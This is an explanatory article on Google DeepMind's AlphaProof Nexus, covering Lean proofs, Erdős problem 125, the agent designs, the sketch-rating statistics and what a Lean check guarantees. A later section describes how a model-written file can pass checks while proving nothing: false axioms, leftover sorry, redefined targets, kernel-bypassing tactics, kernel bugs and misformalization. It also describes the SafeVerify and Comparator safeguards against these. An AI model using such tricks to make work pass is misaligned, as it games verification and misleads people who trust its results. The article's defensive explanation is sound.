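# AlphaProof Nexus: Google DeepMind's AI system for finding computer-checked mathematical proofs

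## What AlphaProof Nexus is and the background needed to follow it

AlphaProof Nexus is Google DeepMind's AI system for finding mathematical proofs. It writes them in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. In 2026, Google DeepMind reported that the system had settled 9 of 353 open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and 44 of 492 conjectures about sequences of whole numbers. Running the models cost a few hundred dollars for each Erdős problem.

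AlphaProof Nexus is a program that sends requests to existing language models, runs Lean on what they write and feeds the error messages back to them. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a general-purpose Google model, writes the proofs. In the most elaborate version of the system, the smaller Gemini 3.0 Flash rates unfinished proofs. The models can be replaced, and in one experiment the developers used smaller ones instead of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

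Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026) released *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* as a preprint on 21 May 2026, and the journal Science published the peer-reviewed version on 8 October. The same day, the Science Media Center Germany published comments on it by three mathematicians in *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026). The main counts were the same in both versions. SMC España's *Diseñan AlphaProof Nexus, una nueva herramienta de IA para abordar demostraciones matemáticas* (2026) and ABC Color's *AlphaProof Nexus* (2026) both reported the Science paper's figure of nine of 353 Erdős problems. In the four and a half months between the two versions, other AI firms published proofs about far more famous problems.

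The preprint has twenty authors, of whom George Tsoukalas, Anton Kovsharov, Sergey Shirobokov and Swarat Chaudhuri contributed equally. Another co-author, Gergely Bérczi of Aarhus University, was the first research mathematician to use the system. The team released its proofs in Lean and in ordinary mathematical prose, which people wrote with the help of drafts from an agent. Outsiders cannot run AlphaProof Nexus itself, as Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zürich pointed out in his comment.

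### Why a proof in prose is costly to trust

Language models could already do research-level mathematics before the preprint came out. In February 2026, entrants in a challenge called First Proof had a week to get their models to answer ten research questions. Mathematicians had chosen the questions because the answers were unlikely to be in the training data. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), the models succeeded on more than half, with varying amounts of human help.

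The difficulty is knowing which half. A model writes a faulty proof in the same confident style as a sound one, and the fault may be in a single line of a long argument, so somebody who knows the field has to read everything to find it. Aarhus University reported that in the second round of First Proof, about thirty expert referees graded four AI systems on ten new problems, which is at most forty answers. Repeated attempts at 353 problems would produce far more text than such a panel could read, and most of it would be wrong.

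Tsoukalas and colleagues argue that turning a finished prose proof into a formal one still requires an expert to validate the prose. They instead have the model write formal proofs from the start and let the computer reject the ones that fail. They describe formal verification as a filter that picks out the proofs worth an expert's time, not as a replacement for the expert.

### How Lean works

Lean is a programming language and a *proof assistant*, meaning software that checks mathematical arguments. A user writes down a statement in Lean's exact notation and then a proof of it. Here is a small example, which says that the square of any whole number from 3 upwards is greater than 4:

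```lean
theorem toy (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ≤ n) : 4 < n * n := by
  have step : 3 * 3 ≤ n * n := sorry
  linarith
```

The first line is the *statement*. It introduces a natural number `n` and an assumption `h` that `n` is at least 3, then gives the claim after the colon. The word `by` begins the proof. At that point Lean has one *goal*, a claim still to be proved, which is `4 < n * n`.

The instructions that follow are *tactics*, commands that close a goal or replace it with simpler ones. The tactic `have` states an intermediate claim, that `n * n` is at least 9, which becomes a second goal. Then `linarith`, a tactic for linear inequalities, derives the original goal from that claim, since any number that is at least 9 is greater than 4.

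The intermediate claim has no proof yet. In its place is `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, which lets Lean check the rest of the file. Lean's *compiler*, the program that checks the file, accepts these three lines with a warning that they contain a `sorry`. A file like this, in which the outline of the argument checks but a marked gap remains, is a *proof sketch*. Replacing `sorry` with `Nat.mul_le_mul h h`, which applies a known fact about multiplying inequalities, finishes the proof.

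The compiler's error messages are as useful as its acceptance of a proof. If someone changed the 4 in the first line to a 9, the theorem would be false, because 3 × 3 is exactly 9. The compiler would stop at `linarith` and report the goal that the tactic failed to close. A person or a language model can use such a message to repair the argument, and AlphaProof Nexus depends on language models doing so.

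Most proofs build on existing definitions and theorems. Mathlib, a library maintained by a large community of volunteers, contains many already written in Lean and also provides `linarith`. Its coverage is uneven, which limits what such a system can attempt. Tsoukalas and colleagues found that the system's successes clustered in combinatorics, convex optimization and number theory, where Mathlib is mature and problems tend to split into manageable pieces. The need for better libraries extends well beyond this system. Thirty-two mathematicians met at Harvard in October 2026, and Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that subject experts guide the building of reusable formal libraries, with formal proof as a supplement to existing practice.

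Lean reliably checks whether a proof establishes a given statement, an advantage that Scientific American's *Mathematicians' Newest Assistants Are Artificially Intelligent* sums up as "It's never wrong." But Lean doesn't check whether the statement matches the question it was meant to express. If the person or program that translated the question into Lean got it slightly wrong, the result is a *misformalization*, and even a flawless proof of it may not answer the original question.

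### Where the problems came from

Announcements of AI successes in mathematics often leave out the failures. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, takes up the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint about this and calls such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". One solution is to run a system on a whole collection of problems and report how many it solves, as DeepMind did. Three such collections are relevant here.

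The first is the catalogue of Erdős problems. Erdős, who died in 1996, left an enormous number of questions, many of them short to state but hard to answer. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, runs a website that lists more than 1,200 problems by Erdős and his collaborators, of which 652 were still open in August 2026. They have become the usual testing ground for AI in mathematics, and Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) calls them the source of AI's greatest mathematical successes. Some of the open problems have resisted serious attempts for decades, but others may have attracted very little attention.

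The website states the problems in ordinary language, but a Lean-based system needs them in Lean. DeepMind took the Lean statements from Formal Conjectures, an open repository of unsolved problems. It attempted all 353 statements of open Erdős problems in the repository at the time, so nobody picked out the promising ones beforehand. The statements did not cover Bloom's whole catalogue, and they do not match his numbering one to one, because a problem with several parts can have several statements. Problem 12, for example, appears in the results as 12(i) and 12(ii). Five of the preprint's authors also co-wrote the paper describing Formal Conjectures, so the test material was partly in-house, although anyone can inspect it.

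The third collection is the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), founded by Neil Sloane. Each entry gives the first terms of a sequence along with formulas, references and remarks. Contributors often notice a pattern in the terms and record it as a conjecture without a proof, and the 492 conjectures came from such remarks. They are generally more modest than the Erdős problems, and many have probably had few readers.

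### A running example: Erdős problem 125

One of the nine problems that AlphaProof Nexus settled needs only school arithmetic and one further idea, the *density* of a set of numbers.

A set S of positive whole numbers has *natural density* d if the fraction of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to S approaches d as N grows. The even numbers have density 1/2, and the squares have density 0 because only about √N of the first N numbers are squares.

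For some sets, the fraction never approaches a single value as N grows. Let S contain the numbers with an odd number of binary digits: 1, then 4 to 7, then 16 to 31, then 64 to 127, and so on. The fraction of numbers in S is 5/15 up to 15, which is exactly 1/3, then 21/31 up to 31, a little over 2/3, and 21/63 up to 63, which is 1/3 again. It keeps swinging between about 1/3 and about 2/3, so S has no natural density. Its *lower density*, the smallest value that the fraction keeps returning to or approaching as N grows, is 1/3. Its *upper density*, the largest such value, is 2/3. Every set has a lower and an upper density, and the natural density exists exactly when the two are equal.

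Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1, which begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10, 12, 13, 27. Let B be the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1, which begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17, 20, 21, 64. The set A + B contains every sum of a member of A and a member of B. For instance, it contains 27, because 10 is in A and 17 is in B. Erdős problem 125 is the question of whether A + B has positive lower density. This means that there is some fixed positive share, however small, such that the sums make up at least that share of the numbers from 1 to N for every large enough N.

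Every number from 0 to 61 is a sum of this kind. The first exceptions are 62 and 63, because the largest members of A and B below 64 are 40 and 21, which add up to only 61. A much longer gap starts at 207, where 36 consecutive numbers are missing for the same reason. A has no members between 121 and 243, and B has none between 85 and 256, so the largest sum before the gap is 121 + 85 = 206. Wide gaps like this recur whenever a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, which happens again and again as the numbers grow.

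A rough count does not settle the question either. Among the first N numbers, A has on the order of N^0.63 members and B on the order of N^0.5. That makes about N^1.13 pairs, in principle more than enough for their sums to cover a fixed share of the numbers up to N. But many pairs give the same sum, and counting pairs doesn't measure how much the sums overlap. Answering the question requires an argument about how the two number bases interact.

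### The systems it grew out of

DeepMind has worked on mathematics with AI since 2018, according to Pushmeet Kohli, its vice president of science. AlphaProof Nexus takes its name and one of its tools from AlphaProof, a system for proving theorems in Lean that the company announced in July 2024. AlphaProof learned by *reinforcement learning*, attempting huge numbers of problems and adjusting itself according to which attempts worked. Lean could check the attempts automatically, but the method needed many formal problems to practise on. The team therefore first trained a Gemini model to translate a million problem statements from English into Lean, as Axios' *Google DeepMind AI becoming a math whiz* (2024) reported. This kind of translation by an AI system is called *autoformalization*.

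The public test was the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading competition for school students. AlphaProof and a companion system for geometry, AlphaGeometry 2, solved four of the six problems. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) presented this as a silver-medal score. Nature published the full method only on 12 November 2025. According to Nature Asia (2025), the researchers acknowledged in that paper that the method has limits on other kinds of difficult problem. Competition problems are hard, but their setters know that a fairly short solution exists, whereas an open problem may have no short solution and its statement may be false.

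The other ancestor is AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind introduced in 2025 to search for computer programs. It keeps a collection of candidate programs, has a language model propose changes to them, then runs and scores the new versions. The better programs become the starting point for further changes, in a loose imitation of natural selection. Seven of the AlphaProof Nexus preprint's twenty authors also signed the AlphaProof paper, and six signed the AlphaEvolve paper. Kohli signed both.

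The evolutionary approach is harder to apply to proofs than to AlphaEvolve's programs because incremental progress is harder to score. A score can show that a program packs shapes into a box or multiplies matrices slightly better than its predecessor. But Lean either accepts or rejects a finished proof, so an attempt that lacks one small step gets the same result as a hopeless one.

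## How the system searches for a proof

Tsoukalas and colleagues built four agents, labelled A to D, from the same parts. Each one gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a Lean file with a gap where the proof should be, and the model edits the file until Lean accepts a complete proof. Agent A, the *basic agent*, runs only this loop. Agent B can also send individual goals to AlphaProof. Agent C does not use AlphaProof, but its workers share their unfinished proofs and build on the better ones, a method from AlphaEvolve. Agent D, the *full-featured agent*, has both additions, and DeepMind used it for the large runs on open problems.

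### What the user provides

An agent starts from a proof sketch that contains only the theorem, the definitions it depends on and a `sorry` in place of the whole proof. The user can add background in ordinary language, or useful facts already written in Lean, but doesn't have to suggest how the proof might go. The user also marks the parts of the file that the agent may change. A simplified file for Erdős problem 125 could look like this:

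```lean
-- (definitions of the sets A and B and of lowerDensity)

-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
-- (room for new definitions and lemmas)
-- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END

theorem problem_125 :
    -- EVOLVE-VALUE-START
    True
    -- EVOLVE-VALUE-END
    ↔ 0 < lowerDensity (A + B) := by
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-START
  sorry
  -- EVOLVE-BLOCK-END
```

The `EVOLVE-BLOCK` markers enclose the places where the agent may write proof steps, new definitions and *lemmas*, which are smaller theorems that help prove the main one. This file has two such places, one above the theorem and one for its proof. The agent must leave everything outside the markers unchanged, because otherwise it could make the problem easy by redefining A, B or lower density.

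The agent may replace the expression between the `EVOLVE-VALUE` markers. Here the expression is the answer to a yes-or-no question. The symbol `↔` means "if and only if", so with `True` the agent has to prove that A + B has positive lower density, and with `False` that it doesn't. The agent can therefore settle whether the conjecture is true, which is useful for open problems because the user usually doesn't know which version has a proof.

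The value can also be a number or a formula. In one problem about an optimization algorithm, the team put the algorithm's parameter schedule between these markers, so the agent had to find a schedule and a proof about it at the same time.

### The basic agent

Agent A runs several subagents in parallel. They all start from the same file and share nothing. As soon as one finds a proof, the program stops the others.

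A subagent works in episodes, and each episode is a single conversation with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program puts the current file into the prompt. The model reasons about the problem in ordinary text and then requests an edit, giving a passage from the file and the text that should replace it. The program makes the edit, compiles the file and sends Lean's response back to the model, which can then correct its mistake or go on to the next step. The episode ends when the model stops requesting edits. In condensed form:

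```python
def subagent(sketch):
    while budget_remains() and has_sorry(sketch):
        draft = episode(sketch)
        if passes_checks(draft):       # compiles, theorem unchanged
            sketch = draft             # otherwise keep the old sketch
    return sketch

def episode(sketch):
    chat = new_conversation(sketch)
    while edit := chat.next_edit():
        sketch = apply_edit(edit, sketch)
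        chat.send(compile_in_lean(sketch))
    return sketch
```

Programmers call the outer loop a *Ralph loop*. It gives a model the same task repeatedly, each time in a fresh conversation, with the files as its only memory. The name, which refers to Ralph Wiggum from The Simpsons, comes from a 2025 blog post by Geoffrey Huntley about using a language model as a software engineer.

In agent A, that memory is the Lean file. If a `sorry` remains at the end of an episode, the subagent adds a comment summarizing what it learned, and the next episode begins with the commented file. Lean ignores comments, so the notes can't affect whether a proof is valid. A note might record that an induction on the number of digits fails because the bound is too weak. Starting fresh discards the long record of failed edits, but also every observation the model didn't write down, and a mistaken note can mislead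 later episodes.

If the file doesn't compile at the end of an episode, or fails the check against the original theorem, the program discards the episode's work and goes back to the previous sketch. A model that has outlined an argument but can't finish one step can mark that step with `sorry`, so that the outline is kept for the next episode.

The prompt for agent A advises the model to study special cases or try to prove a more general version when it gets stuck, and to prefer a clever argument to a long list of cases. Much of the rest of the prompt is about effort. It mentions George Dantzig, who solved two famous open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework, and it forbids the model to leave work for the next session while it still has edits available. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, also called h1, that discourages the model from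 giving up too. Models probably often stopped too early in such loops.

Moalla and colleagues at Meta used agent A as one of the starting points for their system, h1, but changed parts of the loop. In h1, a separate call to a language model reads the transcript of an unsuccessful round and writes a summary of verified progress, lessons from failed attempts and the names of useful lemmas. The model in h1 can also search Mathlib, look up definitions and test fragments of a proof. Agent A has only the editing tool and the compiler's output, so the model has to recall the names of Mathlib's theorems or find them by trial and error.

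### AlphaProof as a tool for small goals

A formal proof contains many steps that a mathematician would skip as obvious. In agent B, the subagent can leave such steps as `sorry` and call AlphaProof to fill them in. Agent D has the same tool, and Gemini is prompted to focus on the key insights and the proof's structure, and to break even easy-looking steps into simple goals for AlphaProof.

AlphaProof searches differently from Gemini. A neural network with 3 billion parameters guides its search, as described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025). Given a goal and its assumptions, the network produces a list of tactics to try and estimates how many more tactics the proof will need.

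AlphaProof uses these outputs to grow a tree. The original goal is the root, and each tactic leads to a new point in the tree that holds whatever is still unproved after that tactic. The unit of search is the *simulation*:

1. Starting at the root, the program follows the tree, choosing at each fork a tactic that looks promising or that it has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a point that it hasn't explored yet, the network proposes several tactics. Lean runs them, and the program discards the ones that cause errors and merges those that lead to the same position.
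3. The program passes the network's estimate for the new point back up the path, which changes the choices in later simulations.

The small Lean example has the goal `3 * 3 ≤ n * n` and the assumption that `n` is at least 3. A tactic that applies the fact about multiplying inequalities proves the goal in one step. Induction on `n` would instead leave two goals to prove. When a tactic splits a goal, AlphaProof favours the part that its network rates as hardest. Proofs of the easier parts do not help if the hardest part turns out to be false.

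AlphaProof keeps one search tree until it finds an answer or uses up its budget. It can do this because any step in a proof attempt can be undone, whereas a chess program has to commit to a move and then search again from the new position.

AlphaProof can return three kinds of answer to a subagent:

- A *proof*, which the program inserts into the file in place of the `sorry`.
- A *disproof*, meaning a proof that the goal is false. If the subagent had claimed `4 * 4 ≤ n * n` instead, AlphaProof could disprove the claim with `n = 3`.
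- A *failure*, meaning that the search ended without either. The goal may be false, or it may be true and too hard.

The program sends disproofs and failures back to Gemini as text. A disproof is more informative than a failure because it shows that the current plan depends on a false claim. But it applies only to the goal as the subagent wrote it, with the assumptions listed there. Agent D's prompt includes an instruction to remove irrelevant assumptions before leaving a `sorry`. If the model removes an assumption that the step needs, AlphaProof may disprove the goal even though the claim was true under its original assumptions.

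Tsoukalas and colleagues typically limited AlphaProof to 400 simulations per goal and also set a time limit, so that a hopeless goal couldn't delay the rest of the system. 400 simulations is a small budget for AlphaProof. Hubert and colleagues used 4,000 to track its progress during training, though they found that the fully trained system solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with only 300.

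AlphaProof also has a mode that uses much more computing power, in which it generates variations of a problem and trains on them before returning to the original. It needed two to three days in this mode for each problem it solved at the 2024 Olympiad. The AlphaProof Nexus team left this mode off and used the computing power for Gemini instead.

### How agents C and D rate unfinished proofs

The subagents of A and B don't share their work, so if one of them finds a useful lemma, the others can't use it. Agents C and D therefore have a shared database of sketches, which Tsoukalas and colleagues call the population. A subagent takes a sketch from the database, works on it for an episode and adds the result as a new sketch.

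This is better than picking sketches at random only if the system can identify which ones are promising. Lean can't help with that, because it returns the same result for every incomplete proof. Counting the gaps doesn't work either. A sketch with a single `sorry` may have moved the entire problem into one lemma, while a sound plan may have ten routine gaps.

The team gave the job to a second language model, the cheaper Gemini 3.0 Flash. A *rater* is a subagent that prompts this model to rank seven sketches from best to worst, with ties allowed. The raters run alongside the subagents that write proofs, so neither group waits for the other.

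The rating prompt lists its criteria in order of importance. The first is whether the strategy could work for the full theorem and whether it relies on brute-force calculation. The second is the quality of the gaps. A sketch may leave a standard technical step unproved, but not the central idea of the proof, and a sketch with acceptable gaps should rate above one with no gaps but a dead-end strategy. Logical correctness is third, perhaps because Lean has already checked every step outside the gaps. The prompt also includes warnings against circular arguments and false claims, and an instruction not to mark a sketch down merely because AlphaProof failed on one of its goals.

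To rank sketches, the model only has to compare the ones in front of it, whereas marks out of ten would have to mean the same thing in every conversation. Ranking seven sketches also gives 21 pairwise comparisons in one call. The team chose seven to balance the information gained from each call against the length of the prompt.

### From rankings to ratings

Each ranking covers only seven sketches, and rankings may disagree. To combine them, Tsoukalas and colleagues used the *Plackett–Luce model*, a standard statistical model of rankings. It gives every sketch a positive number λ, its *strength*. The chance that a sketch comes first in a group is its strength divided by the total strength of the group. The same rule applies to second place among the remaining sketches, and so on.

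Suppose three sketches X, Y and Z have strengths 3, 2 and 1. X comes first with probability 3/6. If it does, Y comes second with probability 2/3, because only Y and Z are left. The ranking X, Y, Z therefore has probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 1/3. For seven sketches, the formula is

```
P(ranking s1, s2, ..., s7)
    = λ1/(λ1 + λ2 + ... + λ7) × λ2/(λ2 + ... + λ7) × ... × λ6/(λ6 + λ7)
```

The system estimates the strengths from the rankings. It uses Bayesian statistics, starting with an assumption about how strengths vary and then updating it using the rankings. The team assumed that each strength follows an exponential distribution whose rate r is also random, with an exponential distribution of rate 1. Averaged over r, the chance that a strength is greater than x is 1/(1 + x).

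Under this rule, half of all sketches have a strength above 1, and about 9% have a strength above 10. If the team had fixed the rate at 1, only about one sketch in 22,000 would have a strength above 10. The chosen distribution therefore allows for a few sketches that are far better than the rest. The team expected the exact choice of distribution to have little effect.

No simple formula gives the updated strengths, so the program draws random samples of them by a method known as *Gibbs sampling*. It discards the first 200 samples, which still depend on the starting point, and averages the next 1,000. Finally it converts the average strength into a rating on a scale like the one for chess players:

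```
rating = 1200 + 400 × log10(average strength)
```

A strength of 1 gives a rating of 1200, a strength of 10 gives 1600 and a strength of 0.1 gives 800. The difference between two ratings depends only on the ratio of the strengths. A 40-point lead means a strength ratio of 10^(40/400), or about 1.26. If these averages are close to the true strengths, the chance that a rater prefers the higher-rated sketch is 1.26/(1.26 + 1), or about 56%.

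| Lead in points | Ratio of strengths | Chance of being preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.26 | 56% |
| 200 | 3.16 | 76% |
| 400 | 10 | 91% |

Gemini 3.0 Flash is therefore only slightly more likely to pick a plan with a 40-point lead than its rival. Even a 400-point lead only predicts which plan the model will pick, and it can pick a well-written plan whose central gap can't be filled. The ratings guide the search, so a bad rating can waste computing time, but it can't make Lean accept a false proof.

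The system uses *Thompson sampling* to choose which seven sketches the raters compare next. For each place, it draws one plausible strength for every sketch and picks the sketch with the highest draw. It often picks strong sketches, but it sometimes picks those with few comparisons, because their plausible strengths vary widely. Ranking these sketches again reduces the uncertainty about them. If the system picks a sketch more than once, it replaces the duplicates with the sketches whose strengths are most uncertain.

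### Choosing which sketch to work on

The system uses the ratings to choose which sketch to develop, through a formula called *P-UCB*, short for "predictor plus upper confidence bound", which gives a bonus to sketches that it has rarely tried. Always developing the top sketch would make every subagent pursue the same idea, and the whole search would fail if that idea turned out to be wrong.

The program first keeps the 64 sketches with the highest ratings and ignores the rest. It rescales their ratings to numbers q between 0 and 1. Then it calculates a score for each one:

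```
score = q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1)
```

Here v is the number of times the system has already picked this sketch, and V is the total for all 64 sketches. The square root covers only V, so the bonus falls quickly each time the system picks this sketch and grows slowly while the system picks others. The constant 0.2 sets the amount of exploration. The team chose both this constant and the limit of 64 by observing what worked.

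Imagine that the system has made 100 picks in total. Sketch X has q = 0.9, and the system has picked it 19 times. Sketch Y has q = 0.4 and only one pick. X scores 0.9 + 0.2 × 10/20 = 1.00, while Y scores 0.4 + 0.2 × 10/2 = 1.40. So Y goes first in spite of its much lower rating. If no ratings change and the system continues to choose between these two, the scores develop like this:

| | Picks of Y | Score of X | Score of Y | Next choice |
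|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1.00 | 1.40 | Y |
| After one more pick of Y | 2 | 1.00 | 1.07 | Y |
| After two more picks of Y | 3 | 1.00 | 0.90 | X |

The search picks Y two more times before it goes back to X. Each time, it produces a new sketch based on Y and adds it to the database with its own rating, leaving Y itself unchanged. If one of the new sketches is good, the search can continue from that sketch, even though Y has lost its bonus.

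If the rescaling runs from the lowest to the highest rating among the 64, the highest-rated sketch always gets 1 and the lowest-rated gets 0, even when all the ratings are within 40 points of each other. Small differences in the raters' preferences could then strongly influence the search.

AlphaProof uses nearly the same formula in its own tree search, which chooses between tactics instead of whole sketches. The main difference is that AlphaProof multiplies the bonus by the probability its network gives to the tactic, so it explores likely tactics sooner. P-UCB has no such factor, so two sketches with the same number of picks get the same bonus.

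### One episode of the full-featured agent

In its standard setup, agent D has ten subagents writing proofs at the same time. Each episode begins when the program uses P-UCB to pick a sketch, along with two others as inspiration. The prompt contains the chosen sketch, its plan in words and AlphaProof's results on the goals of the other two sketches. The program also adds an instruction at random, such as to break up the unsolved goals, combine ideas from earlier attempts or try a new approach. As in AlphaEvolve, the purpose is to vary the attempts, because ten copies of one model with similar prompts could easily produce versions of the same argument.

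The episode then runs like one of agent A's, with AlphaProof available as a second tool. The subagent may make at most 90 edits and 5 requests to AlphaProof. The program submits all the unsolved goals in the file with each request, so five requests can cover many more than five goals. The prompt contains conflicting advice about the edits, with an order to use the tools exhaustively in one passage and a suggestion to make eight to ten small changes in another.

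When the conversation ends, the program checks that the original theorem is intact. It then has AlphaProof try once more to close each goal that still has a `sorry`, even if the subagent has used up its five requests. If this closes all the goals, the file goes to a separate program, SafeVerify, for the final check. If any remain open, the sketch enters the database with AlphaProof's feedback on each one, and the raters later compare it with other sketches.

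Ten subagents build on each other's sketches, so the same small goal can turn up many times. Agent D avoids repeated work with a *goal cache*, a shared record of the goals that AlphaProof has already proved or disproved. For each goal, the program computes a *hash*, a short code that identifies the exact claim and its assumptions. If the code is already in the cache, the program copies the earlier result, including the tactics of the proof. It sends only new goals to AlphaProof, all at the same time.

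Suppose one subagent needs `3 * 3 ≤ n * n` for an approach that later fails. The proof of that inequality stays in the cache, so another subagent that reaches the same goal by a different route gets the proof at once. But the goals must match exactly. If the second goal includes an extra assumption about `n`, its code is different and AlphaProof has to start again. The instruction to remove irrelevant assumptions probably also helps here, since a goal with fewer assumptions is more likely to match an earlier one.

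### An episode on problem 125

Tsoukalas and colleagues illustrate the process with an episode on Erdős problem 125. The subagent has a file containing the fixed statement and an incomplete proof that the sums of A and B have lower density zero. The proof uses powers of 3 that are close to powers of 4. The prompt can also include earlier sketches, their ratings and AlphaProof's results on the open goals.

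Gemini first works through the problem in ordinary language and then sends the open goals to AlphaProof, which proves all but one. The failure could mean that the remaining goal is false or that it is merely too hard, so Gemini has to decide whether to keep or abandon the plan.

Gemini keeps the plan and splits the difficult goal into three simpler lemmas. Lean can check the split while the lemmas are still unproved, so a mistake would show up before AlphaProof spent time on them. Gemini then calls AlphaProof a second time, and AlphaProof proves everything left. The episode ends with a complete Lean proof and a short summary of the attempt in ordinary language.

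## What a Lean check guarantees and what people must still check

The episode on problem 125 ended with a file that Lean accepted. This means the theorem in the file follows from Lean's axioms, unless the proof relies on a bug in Lean. People must still check whether the theorem answers Erdős's question and whether anyone had proved it before.

### What Lean's acceptance establishes

As Lean runs the tactics in a file, they build a *proof term*, a full record of the argument in a much simpler language. A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, then checks this record against fixed rules of logic. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) call this design a natural fit for AI-assisted mathematics because only the kernel has to be trustworthy. If the kernel is *sound*, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs, a language model or tactic can make any number of mistakes without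 producing a false theorem.

The rules start from axioms. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three, and few mathematicians object to any of them. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second lets a user merge objects that count as the same for some purpose, such as 1/2 and 2/4. The third is the axiom of choice, which allows a proof to use an element chosen from any nonempty collection.

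The guarantee also covers only one exact file, checked with one version of Lean and its libraries, as Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey with Terence Tao among its senior authors.

### How a file can compile and prove nothing useful

A user can add axioms to the standard three, including false ones:

```lean
axiom shortcut : ∀ n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → 9 < n * n

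theorem toy (n : ℕ) (h : 3 ≤ n) : 9 < n * n := shortcut n h
```

This is the earlier example in its false form, with 9 in place of 4. Lean still compiles the file because the first line adds the claim as an axiom, and the theorem follows from it. A leftover `sorry` works in much the same way, using a special axiom, `sorryAx`, that proves anything. The command `#print axioms toy` lists every axiom the theorem depends on, so both are easy to find.

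Another way to cheat is to change the question, for example by redefining lower density. Cheating is also possible through tactics, which are programs that run while Lean compiles the file. A malicious tactic can add a theorem to Lean's records without the kernel checking it.

In *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, Sonny built seven small files that all compile. Six are flawed. Five of those appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the other states that 1 is prime. Checking the list of axioms revealed two of the six, and rerunning the proof through the kernel revealed a third. The other three passed every automatic check, including one by a separately written kernel, because their flaws were in the definitions and types, which only a reader could catch.

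### SafeVerify and Comparator

AlphaProof Nexus keeps any file that passes its checks, so without safeguards it would also keep files that cheat. Tsoukalas and colleagues guard against this with SafeVerify, an open-source program that compares a finished file with the original theorem and checks for tricks such as added axioms. Agent A runs SafeVerify at the end of every episode.

Agent D's *validator* works in two stages. The first accepts sketches with gaps marked `sorry` into the shared database but rejects any that change the target theorem. Once no gaps remain, the second stage, SafeVerify, confirms that the proof compiles and uses no forbidden axiom, such as `sorryAx`. Both stages run in isolated containers, because code written by a model could otherwise damage the computer that runs it.

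A person has to check what is between the `EVOLVE-VALUE` markers, because the agent is free to change it. In problem 125, the agent could replace `True` with the question itself, `0 < lowerDensity (A + B)`. The theorem would then be that A + B has positive lower density if and only if A + B has positive lower density. This has a one-step proof but doesn't answer the question, and a reader would notice that immediately. The agent's actual answer was `False`.

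Comparator is a newer checker from Lean's developers. Ganguly, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EUREKA*, use it in a public service for Lean proofs and describe its steps:

1. It builds the original file and the submitted file in separate sandboxes.
2. It checks that the theorem statements, and every definition they rely on, are the same in both.
3. It rejects any remaining gap and any axiom beyond the standard three.
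4. It runs the whole proof through the kernel again, outside the process that built it.

The last step protects against a tactic that bypasses the kernel during compilation. Comparator would also reject a redefinition of lower density, because it compares against the original. Sonny's three undetected files came without an original to compare against.

### Bugs in the kernel

Lean's developers fixed two soundness bugs in the kernel within a week in July 2026. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. According to Lean's release notes of 22 July 2026, this bug did not affect Comparator, and exploiting it required running a malicious program alongside the kernel, where such a program could already bypass the check by more direct means.

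The second bug was more serious. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. Kumar had produced it with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, but it was invalid because it relied on a gap in the kernel's checks. Kiran Gopinathan then reduced it to a short proof of `False`, a statement from which every other statement follows. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix one hour after Gopinathan's report.

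Lean's release notes of 28 July 2026 confirm that this bug could also make Comparator accept a false proof. An independent checker called nanoda did not have the bug, but Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both the kernel's bug and a separate bug that nanoda's developers had only just fixed. A second checker therefore makes it harder, but not impossible, to construct a false proof that passes.

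AlphaProof Nexus ran Lean 4.27, which was released before both bugs were fixed. This is only a weak reason to doubt its results, because exploiting either bug takes an unusual construction, and anyone can recheck the team's published Lean files with a repaired kernel. The preprint also contains prose proofs of all nine Erdős results, which mathematicians can follow without Lean. It has prose proofs of only two of the OEIS results, so the other OEIS results depend more heavily on the software.

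The LessWrong forum post *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* announces a bet on whether a flawed AI-generated proof will pass Comparator within a year and take experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to expose. Under the terms, the flaw can be a bug in Lean or a subtle error in the statement. Developers can fix a bug in Lean for everyone at once, but any new statement may contain an error of its own.

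### When the formal statement is the wrong question

No checker can detect a misformalization. Lean users warned of this risk in the Zulip Chat Archive (2025) while discussing standard files that would set the Lean statements of open problems in advance.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, has an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. A natural attempt to write it in Lean is:

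```lean
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

A Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that allows any numbers in ℕ compiles but is false, because ℕ in Lean includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Mathematicians know that the theorem is true, so a disproof would immediately reveal the mistake. Nobody knows the right answer to an open problem, so an agent that may choose between `True` and `False` could prove or disprove a faulty version without the result revealing the mistake.

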